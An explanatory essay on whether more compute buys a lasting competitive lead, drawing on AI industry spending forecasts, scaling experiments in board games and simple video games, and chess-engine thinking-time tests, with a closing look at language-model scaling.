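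Speeding up the whole industry would be extremely expensive. You estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers is nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double each year, even as chips get cheaper. Six doublings would raise spending from $1 trillion to $64 trillion, about half of what the world now produces in a year. He concludes that spending could grow that much only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

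A lack of money has not yet stopped the expansion of AI compute. A June summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) still concluded, based on Anthropic's plans, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

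The leading companies' spending on compute is also growing at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's is increasing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If they started level, paid the same prices and competed on a 70-point curve, Anthropic would gain 29 points a year on OpenAI. After ten years, the odds would be about 5 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

A general slowdown would make both programs improve more slowly without closing the gap between them. If A's compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year after ten years, both programs would gain 70 points a year and A would keep its 700-point lead. B can catch up only if its compute grows faster than A's. Even if A stopped expanding and B kept doubling its compute every year, B would need another ten years to catch up.

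Slower growth in compute may also slow the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in a model of the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, the paper estimates that agents will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2033, instead of by 2029 if past trends continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute, so its forecast dates would be too late if they can.

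### How long a temporary lead lasts

A gap that eventually closes can still last long enough to matter. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with a stylized projection for software tasks that take a person four hours, starting from equal compute in March 2023. By their formulas, the gap in success rate between the leader and a developer with a fixed budget peaks at 47 percentage points around the start of 2028. It stays above 10 points from about the end of 2024 until late 2032. A company could use those eight years to win customers or political influence that it would keep after losing its technical lead.

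The projection assumes that everyone benefits equally from better hardware and algorithms. Under that assumption, the fixed-budget developer needs about 1.8 years to match one year of the leader's progress. If the leader kept all algorithmic improvements secret, the fixed-budget developer would benefit only from cheaper hardware and would need about eight years. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy could greatly slow convergence, but say a bounded gap still closes if some progress continues to reach everyone. Improvements that work better at large scale also favor the leader, even when everyone knows about them.

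Developers who publish their models for anyone to download are not far behind. Epoch AI finds that the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the delay in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October. These delays show how soon someone with a small fixed budget can obtain a strong model that another company has paid to train. They don't show that such a person could keep up, because many of the companies behind these models are well funded.

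The leader might also lose its reason to keep outspending its competitors. If customers pay for performance that has a ceiling, such as getting a routine task right, each increase in compute adds less revenue than the last. Fogelson and colleagues note that the gap in compute could then shrink as well.

Winner-take-all rewards have the opposite effect. If a government gives a contract to whichever system performs best, a tiny lead is worth as much as a large one, and A could win every time even on a measure where B has almost caught up. The theory of meek and mighty measures does not cover these rewards, because they depend on competitors' rank. The outcome also depends on how the buyer compares the systems. After fifteen years, if the buyer has each program play 100 games against the human, there is a 79% chance that both will win all 100, leaving the buyer no basis for choosing A. If the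 programs play each other instead, A will almost certainly get the contract.

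## Experiments that vary training compute

Most of these examples assume a program that gains 70 rating points per doubling of compute. That is close to the historical slope for chess, which is inflated because it includes some gains from better software. Experiments avoid this problem by using the same method to train many versions of one program with different amounts of compute.

An experimenter can use extra compute to train a larger neural network or to train the same network for longer. A network of fixed size improves quickly at first and then levels off. To measure what compute can achieve when used well, researchers take the highest-rated program at each level of compute, whatever its size, and fit a line called the compute frontier through those programs. If a developer keeps training a network that is too small, it will end up below this line.

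### Hex

Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones chose Hex because enlarging the board is an easy way to make the game harder. He used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, with networks ranging from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved about 2,800 copies of the programs at different points in training and had them play some 700 million games. The best programs played about evenly with MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero and measure how far below it every other program fell.

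On every board, the frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. Along the rise, programs gain about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. This slope gives a compute exponent of 1.25, whereas Jones's remark that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of games implies an exponent of 1. Jones fitted a single slope to all seven board sizes, so it is partly an assumption that the slope is the same on each. The assumption seems reasonable, because fits to the small boards predicted the frontiers on larger ones, and the predictions improved as he included more boards.

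The gap between random and perfect play is wider on larger boards, so closing it takes a larger increase in compute. Jones's fitted values put random play 240 points below perfect play on the 3×3 board and 1,860 points below it on the 9×9 board. (Jones writes that this gap grows by 500 points with each board size, but the fitted values give 270, which agrees better with the 2,000-point gap he mentions for the 9×9 board.) Going from random to perfect play takes about a threefold increase in compute on the smallest board and more than a 4,000-fold increase on the largest. Although the exponent is the same, a perfect player beats a random one at only about 4 to 1 on the 3×3 board, compared with more than 40,000 to 1 on the 9×9 board. A high exponent therefore can't produce dominance in a game where the gap between random and perfect play is small.

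A second analysis by Jones gave an exponent even further above 1. Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if one program beats a second and the second beats a third, the first will beat the third by even more. This fails when programs beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. To check whether cycles had distorted his ratings, Jones rated every program again using only its games against a single top program. The results were noisier but had the same shape, and the slope rose to 600 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, for an exponent of 1.5. A program with ten times its opponent's compute would have odds of winning of about 18 to 1 on the first estimate and 32 to 1 on the second.

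### Connect Four and Pentago

In their 2022 study, Neumann and Gros applied the same training method to two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. Connect Four players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Pentago players take turns placing a marble and then rotating a quarter of the board, and the first to line up five wins. A Pentago player has up to 288 options per turn, compared with 7 in Connect Four.

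The exponent was 0.55 in both games, or about 66 Elo points per doubling of training compute. At that rate, a player trained with ten times its opponent's compute has odds of only about 3.5 to 1. Because the two games differ so much in their number of options, the researchers suggested that whole classes of games may share the same exponent. The evidence for this is weak, since they tested only two games and trained both with the same code and nearly the same settings.

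The researchers did rule out some ways the slope could be an artifact. They trained each network six times from different random starting points, so the frontier might have consisted of lucky runs, but averaging the six runs barely changed the exponent. The ratings might also have depended on which programs were in the pool. To test this, they made weaker versions of a perfect Connect Four solver by adding random errors, and rated their trained programs only by games against these versions. They did this for network size and got an exponent close to the original 0.88.

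The size exponent is higher because it describes networks that have as much training as they can use. When compute is limited, a larger network gets less training. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of ten times the compute is a network about four times as large, with the rest going to longer training. They estimated that if the same rule held for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, DeepMind could have made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero stronger with the same compute by using networks up to a hundred times larger.

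Nobody has settled why Hex has a much higher exponent. Neumann and Gros suggest that the games themselves may differ, or that the networks do, since Jones made his both deeper and wider while they changed only the width. The training settings could also matter. Neumann and Gros deliberately left almost all settings at the defaults of a public code library, whereas Jones wrote his own version of AlphaZero and adjusted it in many ways for small boards. In research on language models, exponents changed when later researchers chose better training settings, and Neumann and Gros warn that theirs could change too. Neither study trained one program with the same settings on both Hex and Connect Four, which would help separate these explanations.

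### Ratings without an opponent

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured similar slopes in two games in which an AI agent acts alone. Starpilot is a simple space shooter, and Craftax is a harder game in which the agent explores, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. They trained the agents by trial and error, without the look-ahead search that AlphaZero uses.

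An agent without an opponent can't be rated on wins and losses against other players, so the researchers compared agents' scores instead. They set aside 1,024 versions of each environment and had every agent play all of them. An agent earned a win over another by scoring higher on the same version, and a tie counted as half a win for each. The researchers then fitted Elo ratings to the win rates and set the rating of a randomly acting agent to zero.

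The ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, which gives exponents of 0.60 and 0.56 for the odds that one agent outscores another. The agents never play each other, so neither can exploit the other's weaknesses. The margin of victory also doesn't affect the odds, so a customer who cares about the score itself learns little from them. If one agent always scores 100, an agent that always scores 101 wins every comparison, while an agent that scores 1,000 on half the versions and 99 on the rest wins only half, though most users would prefer it.

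The straight line also depends on using ratings. Zheng and colleagues tried fitting one to the average score, the usual measure in this field. In Craftax the line did not fit even the smaller training runs, and its forecast for a larger run was far off. They attribute this to rewards that don't rise smoothly as an agent learns. Elo can therefore follow a log-linear curve even when what the agent achieves improves very unevenly.

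Of these studies, only this one forecast the ratings of much larger training runs and then carried out those runs. The researchers fitted their lines to training runs of 10^15 to 10^17 arithmetic operations and tested the forecasts on runs with 10 and 100 times the compute of the largest.

| Environment | Compute (operations) | Forecast rating | Actual rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | −41 |
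| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | +45 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | −80 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | −81 |

The forecasts are good for so large an extrapolation. But the 80-point shortfall is slightly more than either agent should gain from doubling its compute, so both performed as if they had less than half the compute they used. Measured from the fitted line at 10^17 operations, the agents gained an average of about 200 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 183 in Craftax, which would lower the exponents to about 0.50 and 0.46.

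In Craftax, most of the slowdown came in the last step, from 10^18 to 10^19 operations. Among networks of the size that the researchers' formula recommended, the rating rose by 123 points over that step, while the line predicted 224. The agent reached 54% on the benchmark, well short of a perfect score (the previous best published result was 20.6%). The line may be starting to bend, or the formula may have recommended the wrong network size or training settings. The researchers did not test alternatives at the largest scale because of the cost.

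Results in Craftax were also irregular at much smaller scales. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and won again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the agents were replacing one skill with another. The agents first learned to fight enemies for rewards, then learned to enter the dungeon, where the rewards are greater, and stopped fighting on the way. Replacing a skill doesn't require a larger network, so the smaller one benefited from getting more practice with the same compute. The researchers conclude that a single scaling law may not hold in every environment.

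### Comparing the exponents

The table converts all these slopes to the same units. It also includes Oware, from an appendix to the 2022 study by Neumann and Gros.

| Environment | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Compute exponent (α) | Compute factor for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, games against all programs | 500 | 151 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Hex, games against one top program | 600 | 181 | 1.5 | 5 |
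| Starpilot | 241 | 73 | 0.60 | 46 |
| Craftax | 224 | 67 | 0.56 | 61 |
| Connect Four | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 66 |
| Pentago | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 66 |
| Oware | 148 | 45 | 0.37 | about 500 |

Four of the six environments have exponents between 0.55 and 0.60, close to the 0.58 of the 70-point curve, so the odds in them rise more slowly than compute. Hex is the only one of the six in which the odds rise faster than compute. The Oware figure is the least reliable because the largest networks did not train properly, which the researchers say interfered with the estimate.

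The agreement among the four results is encouraging because they involve two very different training methods. But they come from only two research groups, and Starpilot and Craftax are not contests. The historical slope for chess programs also gives an exponent of about 0.6, but for the number of positions a program examines per second while playing, not for training compute. The similarity may be a coincidence.

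Ratings from different studies are also hard to compare. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged programs could vary significantly when the researchers rated them alongside different programs. It therefore calls comparisons of Elo ratings across papers unreliable. Jones's two slopes for the same Hex programs, 500 and 600, give some idea of how much the rating method can matter. Differences in method could easily explain the spread among the four exponents near 0.6, but they could not plausibly explain the whole gap between Hex and the other games, since the exponent for Hex is more than twice as high.

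*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard for judging these slopes. It proves that a system that makes several independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in attempts. This is the lottery model with an exponent of 1.

A Starpilot agent whose score varies between attempts would beat its own single attempts at odds of 10 to 1 if it could play each version ten times and keep its best score. Training a new agent with ten times the compute gives odds of only 4 to 1. By this standard, training compute is rather unproductive in every environment but Hex. But training also improves the first attempt, which matters because a player in a real contest usually can't take back a bad move.

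All six environments are small or simple. Reaching perfect play on the largest Hex board took less than three hours of training on one consumer graphics card. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to a controlled experiment with a full-sized game. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, they trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to play chess. The models first learned from records of human games and then practiced on chess puzzles, with a reward for each full solution.

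During this second stage, the share of puzzles that a model solved on its first attempt rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. The models did not play one another, so the results do not provide an Elo slope or an exponent. This trend cannot continue indefinitely because the share cannot exceed 100%, and Shen and colleagues treat it as the early part of an S-shaped curve.

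The experiment casts doubt on a single exponent for training compute. Models first trained on more human games improved faster when they then practiced on puzzles. The best share of compute to use for puzzle practice also changed with total compute. For a model with 20 million parameters, it rose from 5% to 32% as the total increased. A developer who doubles the compute for only one kind of training may therefore get a different slope from one who doubles the total and divides it well.

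### Where the line ends

Hex, Connect Four and Pentago each have a maximum playing strength, which the programs reached or approached. In Connect Four, the ratings stopped rising once the programs were within about ten points of a perfect solver. For Pentago, Neumann and Gros built a near-perfect opponent by giving their best program ten times as much search and a four-terabyte database of perfect moves for the first half of the game. Ratings also levelled off in Pentago as the largest programs approached this opponent's strength.

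In both games, the frontier remained a straight line until it reached perfect play, so someone who saw only the weaker programs would have had no reason to expect the gains to stop. The approach to perfect play may have been more gradual in Hex, where Jones found that a smooth S-shaped curve fitted his data about as well as a straight line that stops abruptly. He chose the straight line because its parameters are easier to interpret.

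Each step up in the size of the Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that continued beyond the 9×9 board, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much as a 9×9 board. Any finite game has a best strategy, even if nobody knows it. In Hex, a player who follows it wins at least half of their games if the players take turns going first, so no opponent can earn a higher rating. Playing strength therefore has a limit, although Fogelson and colleagues suggest that it might rise without limit in a game without draws whose best strategy is unknown. In larger games, it is still unknown how many rating points are left to gain and how much compute they would take.

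In Oware and checkers, larger networks began to do worse than smaller ones well before play was perfect. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that this happened in Oware because the program received the board as a list of whole numbers instead of the yes-or-no values used for the other two games. They had seen a similar failure in a toy problem, and it disappeared when they let a new network replace the old one only after beating it.

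Their later paper on AlphaZero, which added checkers, offers a different explanation based on how these games end. In Connect Four and Pentago the board fills up, so two games rarely finish in the same position. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few remain, so the same endings recur. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a checkers board. The hundred or so most common positions in Oware are all openings, but beyond those, endgames soon make up more than 80% of the positions that the program encounters most often.

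A small network has room to learn little more than the openings, while a large one goes on to learn the endgames. Neumann and Gros think the large network then has trouble keeping its knowledge of openings up to date as its play improves, because the value of an opening position depends on how well both sides play afterward. The value of a position near the end hardly changes during training, since the outcome is already almost certain. A large network could therefore get stuck with accurate knowledge of endgames and outdated knowledge of openings. It would lose more than it gained, because even a weak program can find the right move in most endgames by searching through the few moves that remain.

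The training records of the largest Oware network fit this account. Its errors on late positions fell throughout training, while its errors on early positions fell and then rose. But the researchers present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and it is complicated by their finding that removing all late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, possibly because the distinction between early and late positions only partly matches what the network learns. In checkers, the change from openings to endgames is more gradual and harder to study.

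A developer who notices such a reversal can go back to a smaller network, so the compute frontier doesn't have to fall. In Oware, the frontier followed a straight line over several orders of magnitude of compute, although none of the largest networks were on it. The developer has still wasted the compute used to train the larger networks, and once the smaller ones stop improving, more hardware won't help until someone finds a better training method. Neumann and Gros point out that chess and Go do not shrink to a small set of endings in the same way, because checkmate can come while many pieces remain and a Go board is usually crowded at the end. If their explanation is right, this failure should be less likely in those games.

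## Experiments that vary thinking time in chess

Testers measure how much thinking time helps a chess program by having it play a copy of itself that gets more time. Both sides run the same software, so the result excludes gains from better programming, which the historical slope includes.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, ran some of the earliest tests of this kind in the late 1970s with his chess machine, Belle. (He is not the Thompson who compiled the historical ratings.) In one test, Belle played 20-game matches against a copy that looked one turn further ahead. The three-turn version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-turn version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-turn version. These scores correspond to leads of about 240 and 170 rating points for the version that looked further ahead, although with so few games either figure could be off by 100 points or more.

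Thompson then had versions that looked four to nine turns ahead all play one another. Up to six turns, each extra turn added about 250 points. If an extra turn multiplies the number of positions by 5.5, that comes to about 100 points per doubling, or a compute exponent of 0.83. Thompson recalled the same figure of 100 points for machines of that era in a 2005 oral history. Beyond six turns, each extra turn added less, and Thompson stopped at nine because the games took too long.

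### A slope that keeps falling

Hippke ran much larger tests with Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and posted the results on the forum LessWrong. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes about 10,000 games against slower copies of Stockfish and against older programs. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke started at 17.5 million positions per move and halved the thinking time twelve times, to about 4,300 positions.

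Stockfish lost 14 points in the first halving and 335 in the last. Single steps are noisy, and the 14-point figure comes from only 100 games and is about as large as its standard error. Averaging over four doublings at a time reduces the noise and shows that Stockfish gained 225 points per doubling at the smallest budgets, 101 in the middle and 24 at the largest. In a similar test of Houdini 3, a leading program from 2013, the gains declined more smoothly, from 303 points per doubling at 2,000 positions per move to 79 at 2 million.

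In these tests, the gain per doubling shrinks as thinking time increases, passing through the 70 points that chess programmers often quote as a constant. The following table converts four slopes from different parts of the curve into exponents.

| Thinking time | Elo per doubling | Compute exponent (α) | Compute factor for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 300 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle range | 70 | 0.58 | 52 |
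| Large | 30 | 0.25 | about 10,000 |
| Stockfish 8's top step | 14 | 0.12 | about 400 million |

The last column is too optimistic because it is calculated with a constant slope over the 400 points. On a log-linear curve, every 400-point gain requires the same multiple of compute. When the slope falls, the multiple grows, so the compute needed for a fixed edge rises faster than exponentially. Starting from 2,000 positions per move, Houdini 3 needed 2.5 times the compute for its first 400 points, then 3.0, 4.1 and 6.9 times for the next three steps of 400. A fifth step would take at least 19 times the compute, unless the slope rose again.

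Old programs on new machines show the same pattern. Hippke (2021) reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that the 1990s program Rebel 6 gained only about 274 points from 200 times the compute, or 36 per doubling. The estimate is rough because it comes from 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, of which Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest. On these figures, hardware explains about 23% of the progress in chess programs over 25 years. In a comparison of two Stockfish versions eight years apart, it explains about half. The split between hardware and software is not fixed, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points as compute grows.

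Self-play also tends to exaggerate differences in strength. Hippke points out that Stockfish 13 leads Stockfish 3 by 631 points in the project's own tests but by only 379 on a rating list that includes many other programs. An exponent measured between copies of one program may therefore be too high for games between unrelated programs.

### What Hippke's formula implies

Hippke fitted these results with a formula that takes the logarithm of compute twice, but described it only in words, without giving its parameters. Read literally, it is

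rating = a + b × log(log(compute))

This puts it on the dividing line in Fogelson and colleagues' theorem, where a richer developer's lead stays constant. The gain per doubling shrinks toward zero, as Hippke says, but the rating has no maximum.

The literal formula can't hold indefinitely in chess. On such a curve, squaring compute always adds the same number of points. Stockfish 8's largest budget in positions per move is almost exactly the square of its smallest, and increasing the budget from the smallest to the largest added 1,400 points. Squaring compute again, to about 300 trillion positions per move, would add another 1,400 and bring the rating to 4,700, far above the roughly 3,600 that Princeton CITP gives for perfect play.

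Gains also decline faster than the formula predicts. If compute is counted in positions, the gain per doubling should roughly halve over the range Hippke tested, but the measured gain fell by far more. Starting the count at a higher number of positions improves the fit, though not enough for Houdini 3, whose gains shrank by about 13% with each doubling. If that continued, its future gains would total about 550 points, and its rating would level off around 3,750.

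In a long rivalry, a richer developer's lead would eventually disappear if the skill curve levels off, but would persist if the curve stays log-linear. The two curves are hard to tell apart over the eleven doublings in the Houdini data.

### Recent versions of Stockfish

Stockfish has changed a lot since version 8. Version 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network to judge positions, and later versions have improved it. The project's wiki page, *Useful data*, reports matches in which Stockfish 14 got between one and eight times as much time as Stockfish 17. Each match had more than 70,000 games, so the random error is small.

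Nearly all games between top programs of similar strength end in draws when they start from balanced openings, especially if the games are long, according to the Stockfish project's FAQ. Many testers therefore start from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage, and have the programs play each position twice, switching sides. The program that does better over the two games wins the pair.

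In the table, short games give each side 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, and long games give six times as much. The slopes are averages over the three doublings of Stockfish 14's time. The last column uses the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, where a pair counts double if one program won both games.

| Games | Openings | Elo per doubling | Compute exponent (α) | Each doubling multiplies the pair ratio by |
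|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Unbalanced | 61 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
| Short | Balanced | 41 | 0.34 | 4.4 |
| Long | Unbalanced | 39 | 0.33 | 3.7 |
| Long | Balanced | 21 | 0.18 | 3.3 |

The Elo slope varies almost threefold across these conditions, even though the programs are the same. Odds of 10 to 1 would take about 95 times the compute at 61 points per doubling, and about 400,000 times at 21. The openings and the length of the games account for most of what determines Stockfish's slope, so a single figure is incomplete without them.

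Tests of other programs and versions show similar gains per doubling of thinking time. Pohl (2025) gave the program Torch 30% more time in games of three minutes a side with unbalanced openings, and Torch gained 20 points, or about 53 per doubling. In an older test in *Useful data*, Stockfish gained 218 points when given eight times as long, or 73 per doubling. With eight processor threads instead of extra time, it gained only 179 points, because the threads duplicate some of one another's work. A competitor who buys more processors instead of faster ones should therefore expect a slightly smaller gain per doubling of compute.

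### How draws hide an advantage

Draws are the most obvious reason for the flattening. When Stockfish 17 played Stockfish 14 in long games from balanced openings, with equal time, it won 13,475 pairs of games and lost 131. Its rating lead was only 72 points, equivalent to odds of 1.5 to 1, because the other 22,234 pairs were tied. According to its release announcement, Stockfish 19, the latest version, leads Stockfish 18 by up to 44 points but wins more than three times as many pairs as it loses.

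Draws can also limit the lead. If the weaker program can always draw 80% of its games, it scores at least 40%, so no opponent, however strong, can lead it by more than about 70 Elo points.

Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess program Rebel, measured the effect of doubling thinking time for eleven programs in rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* (2021). Each program played against itself with twice the time on one side, from one second per move against two up to eight against sixteen. The wins per loss in this table follow from Schröder's scores and draw rates.

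| Program | Doubling | Elo gain | Draws | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 1 to 2 seconds | 121 | 39% | 3.6 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 8 to 16 seconds | 112 | 44% | 3.5 |
| Stockfish 11 | 1 to 2 seconds | 88 | 65% | 6.1 |
| Stockfish 11 | 8 to 16 seconds | 54 | 76% | 4.4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 1 to 2 seconds | 38 | 84% | 5.2 |
| Stockfish 14 | 8 to 16 seconds | 24 | 89% | 4.4 |

Fruit, a much weaker program than Stockfish 14, gains three to five times as much rating from a doubling of thinking time, but slightly less in wins per loss. In *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021), written while Schröder's games were still running, Larry Kaufman expected such high draw rates to produce small Elo gains per doubling even if the ratio of wins to losses was huge. The ratios for Stockfish 14 support this, though they rest on few decisive games.

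The cleanest comparison comes from Adam Hair, who tested the program Gaviota for a forum discussion, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* As the number of positions searched per move rose from 2,000 to 128,000, the gain from doubling it again fell from 194 Elo points to 124, or by 36%. When Hair left out the draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245, or by 8%.

Without draws, Gaviota's exponent is therefore about 2 throughout, instead of falling from 1.6 to 1.0. The exponent of 2 applies to rivals who keep playing until somebody wins. At the top of this range, Gaviota with twice the time has 4 to 1 odds of winning the first decisive game.

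But leaving out the draws probably overcorrects. Suppose that a game is drawn unless one side outplays the other by some margin, and that luck follows the same curve as in the Elo formula. A wider margin then raises the stronger player's ratio of wins to losses even if neither player changes, because the weaker player needs much more luck to win. Applied to Hair's results, this model gives an underlying gain per doubling that falls by 22%, from about 210 points to 165. Draws would then account for between two-fifths and four-fifths of Gaviota's flattening, depending on how one treats them.

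The Stockfish 14 results are similar. From short games to long ones, the Elo slope falls by 36% with unbalanced openings and 48% with balanced ones. If performance is measured by the logarithm of the pair ratio instead, the slope falls by only 16% to 19%.

### Near-perfect play or weaker returns to search

The rest of the flattening could mean that programs are running out of mistakes to correct, or that searching further has become a poor way to find the ones that remain.

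Some evidence points to a ceiling on what extra thinking time can gain. *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026) asked whether fast games inflate ratings, and John Kominek replied with results from a 2023 experiment. He had versions of Stockfish play themselves at up to 537 million positions per move. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 rose past 4,000 with no sign of leveling off, whereas those of versions 12 to 15.1, which use the neural network, leveled off near 3,600. Kominek found that the newer versions could always draw from some of the openings, however much time their opponents had, so in those openings they had in effect reached the ceiling, at least against copies of themselves.

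As Kominek says, his 4,000-point ratings do not measure real strength. Stockfish 10 was rated higher than Stockfish 11 because it exploited weaker copies of itself more thoroughly, but it lost their direct games. The experiment still shows that an older program can keep gaining in self-play at budgets where a newer one has stopped. Searching 537 million positions per move, Stockfish 11 won 122 games, drew 487 and lost 39 against a copy searching half as many, a gain of about 45 points.

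Forecasts of the ceiling are less certain. In a test posted to the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Komodo 9.3 gained 144 rating points from its first doubling of thinking time and 51 from its eighth. In the same thread, Kai Laskos extrapolated this decline and estimated that Komodo would stop gaining, and would draw every game against itself, at a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. In a test described in *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns*, Stockfish 14 with five minutes drew all twelve games against a copy with an hour. But even if only 85% of such games end in draws, twelve draws in a row will happen about one time in seven.

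Top programs still played imperfectly under Schröder's faster conditions. With sixteen times as much time, Stockfish 14 scored 67% against a copy of itself that had one second per move, so the faster copy was still making mistakes that lost it games. New versions of Stockfish also keep beating old ones.

Other results suggest that search itself has diminishing returns. *Useful data* reports that looking one turn further ahead adds 186 points when Stockfish goes from eight turns to nine, but only 52 when it goes from seventeen to eighteen. Draws explain part of this decline too. A better test is to measure how much extra time Stockfish 14 needs to play evenly with Stockfish 17, because an even match means equal strength on any rating scale. Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time in short games and sixteen times as much in long ones. Extra time therefore makes up for less of the difference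 in software when both programs already have plenty of it, although this may only be because Stockfish 17 uses long thinking times better.

To separate these causes, testers would need to measure errors directly. In endgames with few pieces, databases give the correct result for every position, so a tester could count how often a program throws away a win or a draw at each thinking time. If the error rate kept falling by the same proportion with every doubling while the rating flattened, draws and the ceiling would be responsible. If the error rate stopped falling well above zero, search would be responsible. In the discussion of Hair's results, H. G. Muller suggested a test that also covers positions with more pieces. Games would start from positions on the border between a win and a draw, where even a slight improvement in play should change the result.

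Each explanation has a different bearing on the skeptical argument:

- If draws cause the flattening, the rating curve understates how much better the program has become. The weaker side's ability to hold a draw is still real, and it protects that side in any rivalry where a stalemate is good enough. It offers no protection where somebody has to win.
- If programs are approaching perfect play, the flattening reflects the ceiling in chess, which machine design need not share.
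- If search yields less, skeptics have their best evidence, because the cost of an edge then grows faster than exponentially even when the edge is measured in odds. Even so, the result applies to one program that does nothing but search longer.

Hair's data and the Stockfish matches suggest that draws are a large part of the explanation, and often the largest part. But draws do not explain everything. Nobody seems to have run the error-rate test at the budgets where Stockfish levels off.

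### Spending on training and thinking time together

All these tests hold the program fixed, but a developer with more compute can also train a better one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones measured how training compute and search compute trade off in Hex. During training, every program examined 64 positions before each move. Jones then tested finished programs with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

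Each network's rating followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so more thinking time alone eventually stopped helping. Better-trained networks needed less search to reach the same rating. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times the compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the thinking-time compute. This trade-off held until the program was examining only a single position.

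Jones was surprised that training could substitute for thinking time so easily, since improving a single decision seems to take much less compute than improving a whole network. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* explains that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. Thinking longer about a single important decision therefore takes little compute.

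The trade-off also shows that a curve with one input can leave out much of the gain from increasing both. Ten times the training compute adds about 500 points in Hex. If fifteen times the thinking time adds the same, then ten times the thinking time adds about 425. A developer who multiplies both by ten would gain about 925 points, or 278 per doubling of both. That gives an exponent of 2.3, compared with 1.25 for training alone and about 1.1 for thinking time alone.

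This calculation holds only where both curves are still rising steadily. Random play is 1,860 points below perfect play on the 9×9 board, so two such steps would cover nearly the whole range. No comparable measurement combines the two inputs for chess. The flat end of Stockfish's thinking-time curve doesn't show how much stronger the engine would be if its developers spent some of the same money on a better network.

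## Whether general-purpose AI follows the same pattern

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also tend to improve by similar steps each time their developers multiply the compute. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord asks whether this is impressive, starting with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for elite high-school students, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, whether the compute was used for training or for thinking time. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute. Computer scientists usually take this as a sign that a method works by brute force and that the problem is intractable for it.

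Ord's other examples are just as steep. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each new model used about 70 times the training compute of the one before. In OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling, cutting a model's loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, a level of efficiency Ord calls "shockingly unimpressive".

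As with Elo, the figures depend on the scale. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the next token of a text. A loss of 6 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.25%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%. The million-fold increase that halved the loss therefore also made the right token about 20 times as likely. That gain is much larger than a factor of two but still small for a million-fold increase, equivalent to an exponent of about 0.2, and neither figure measures how useful the model became.

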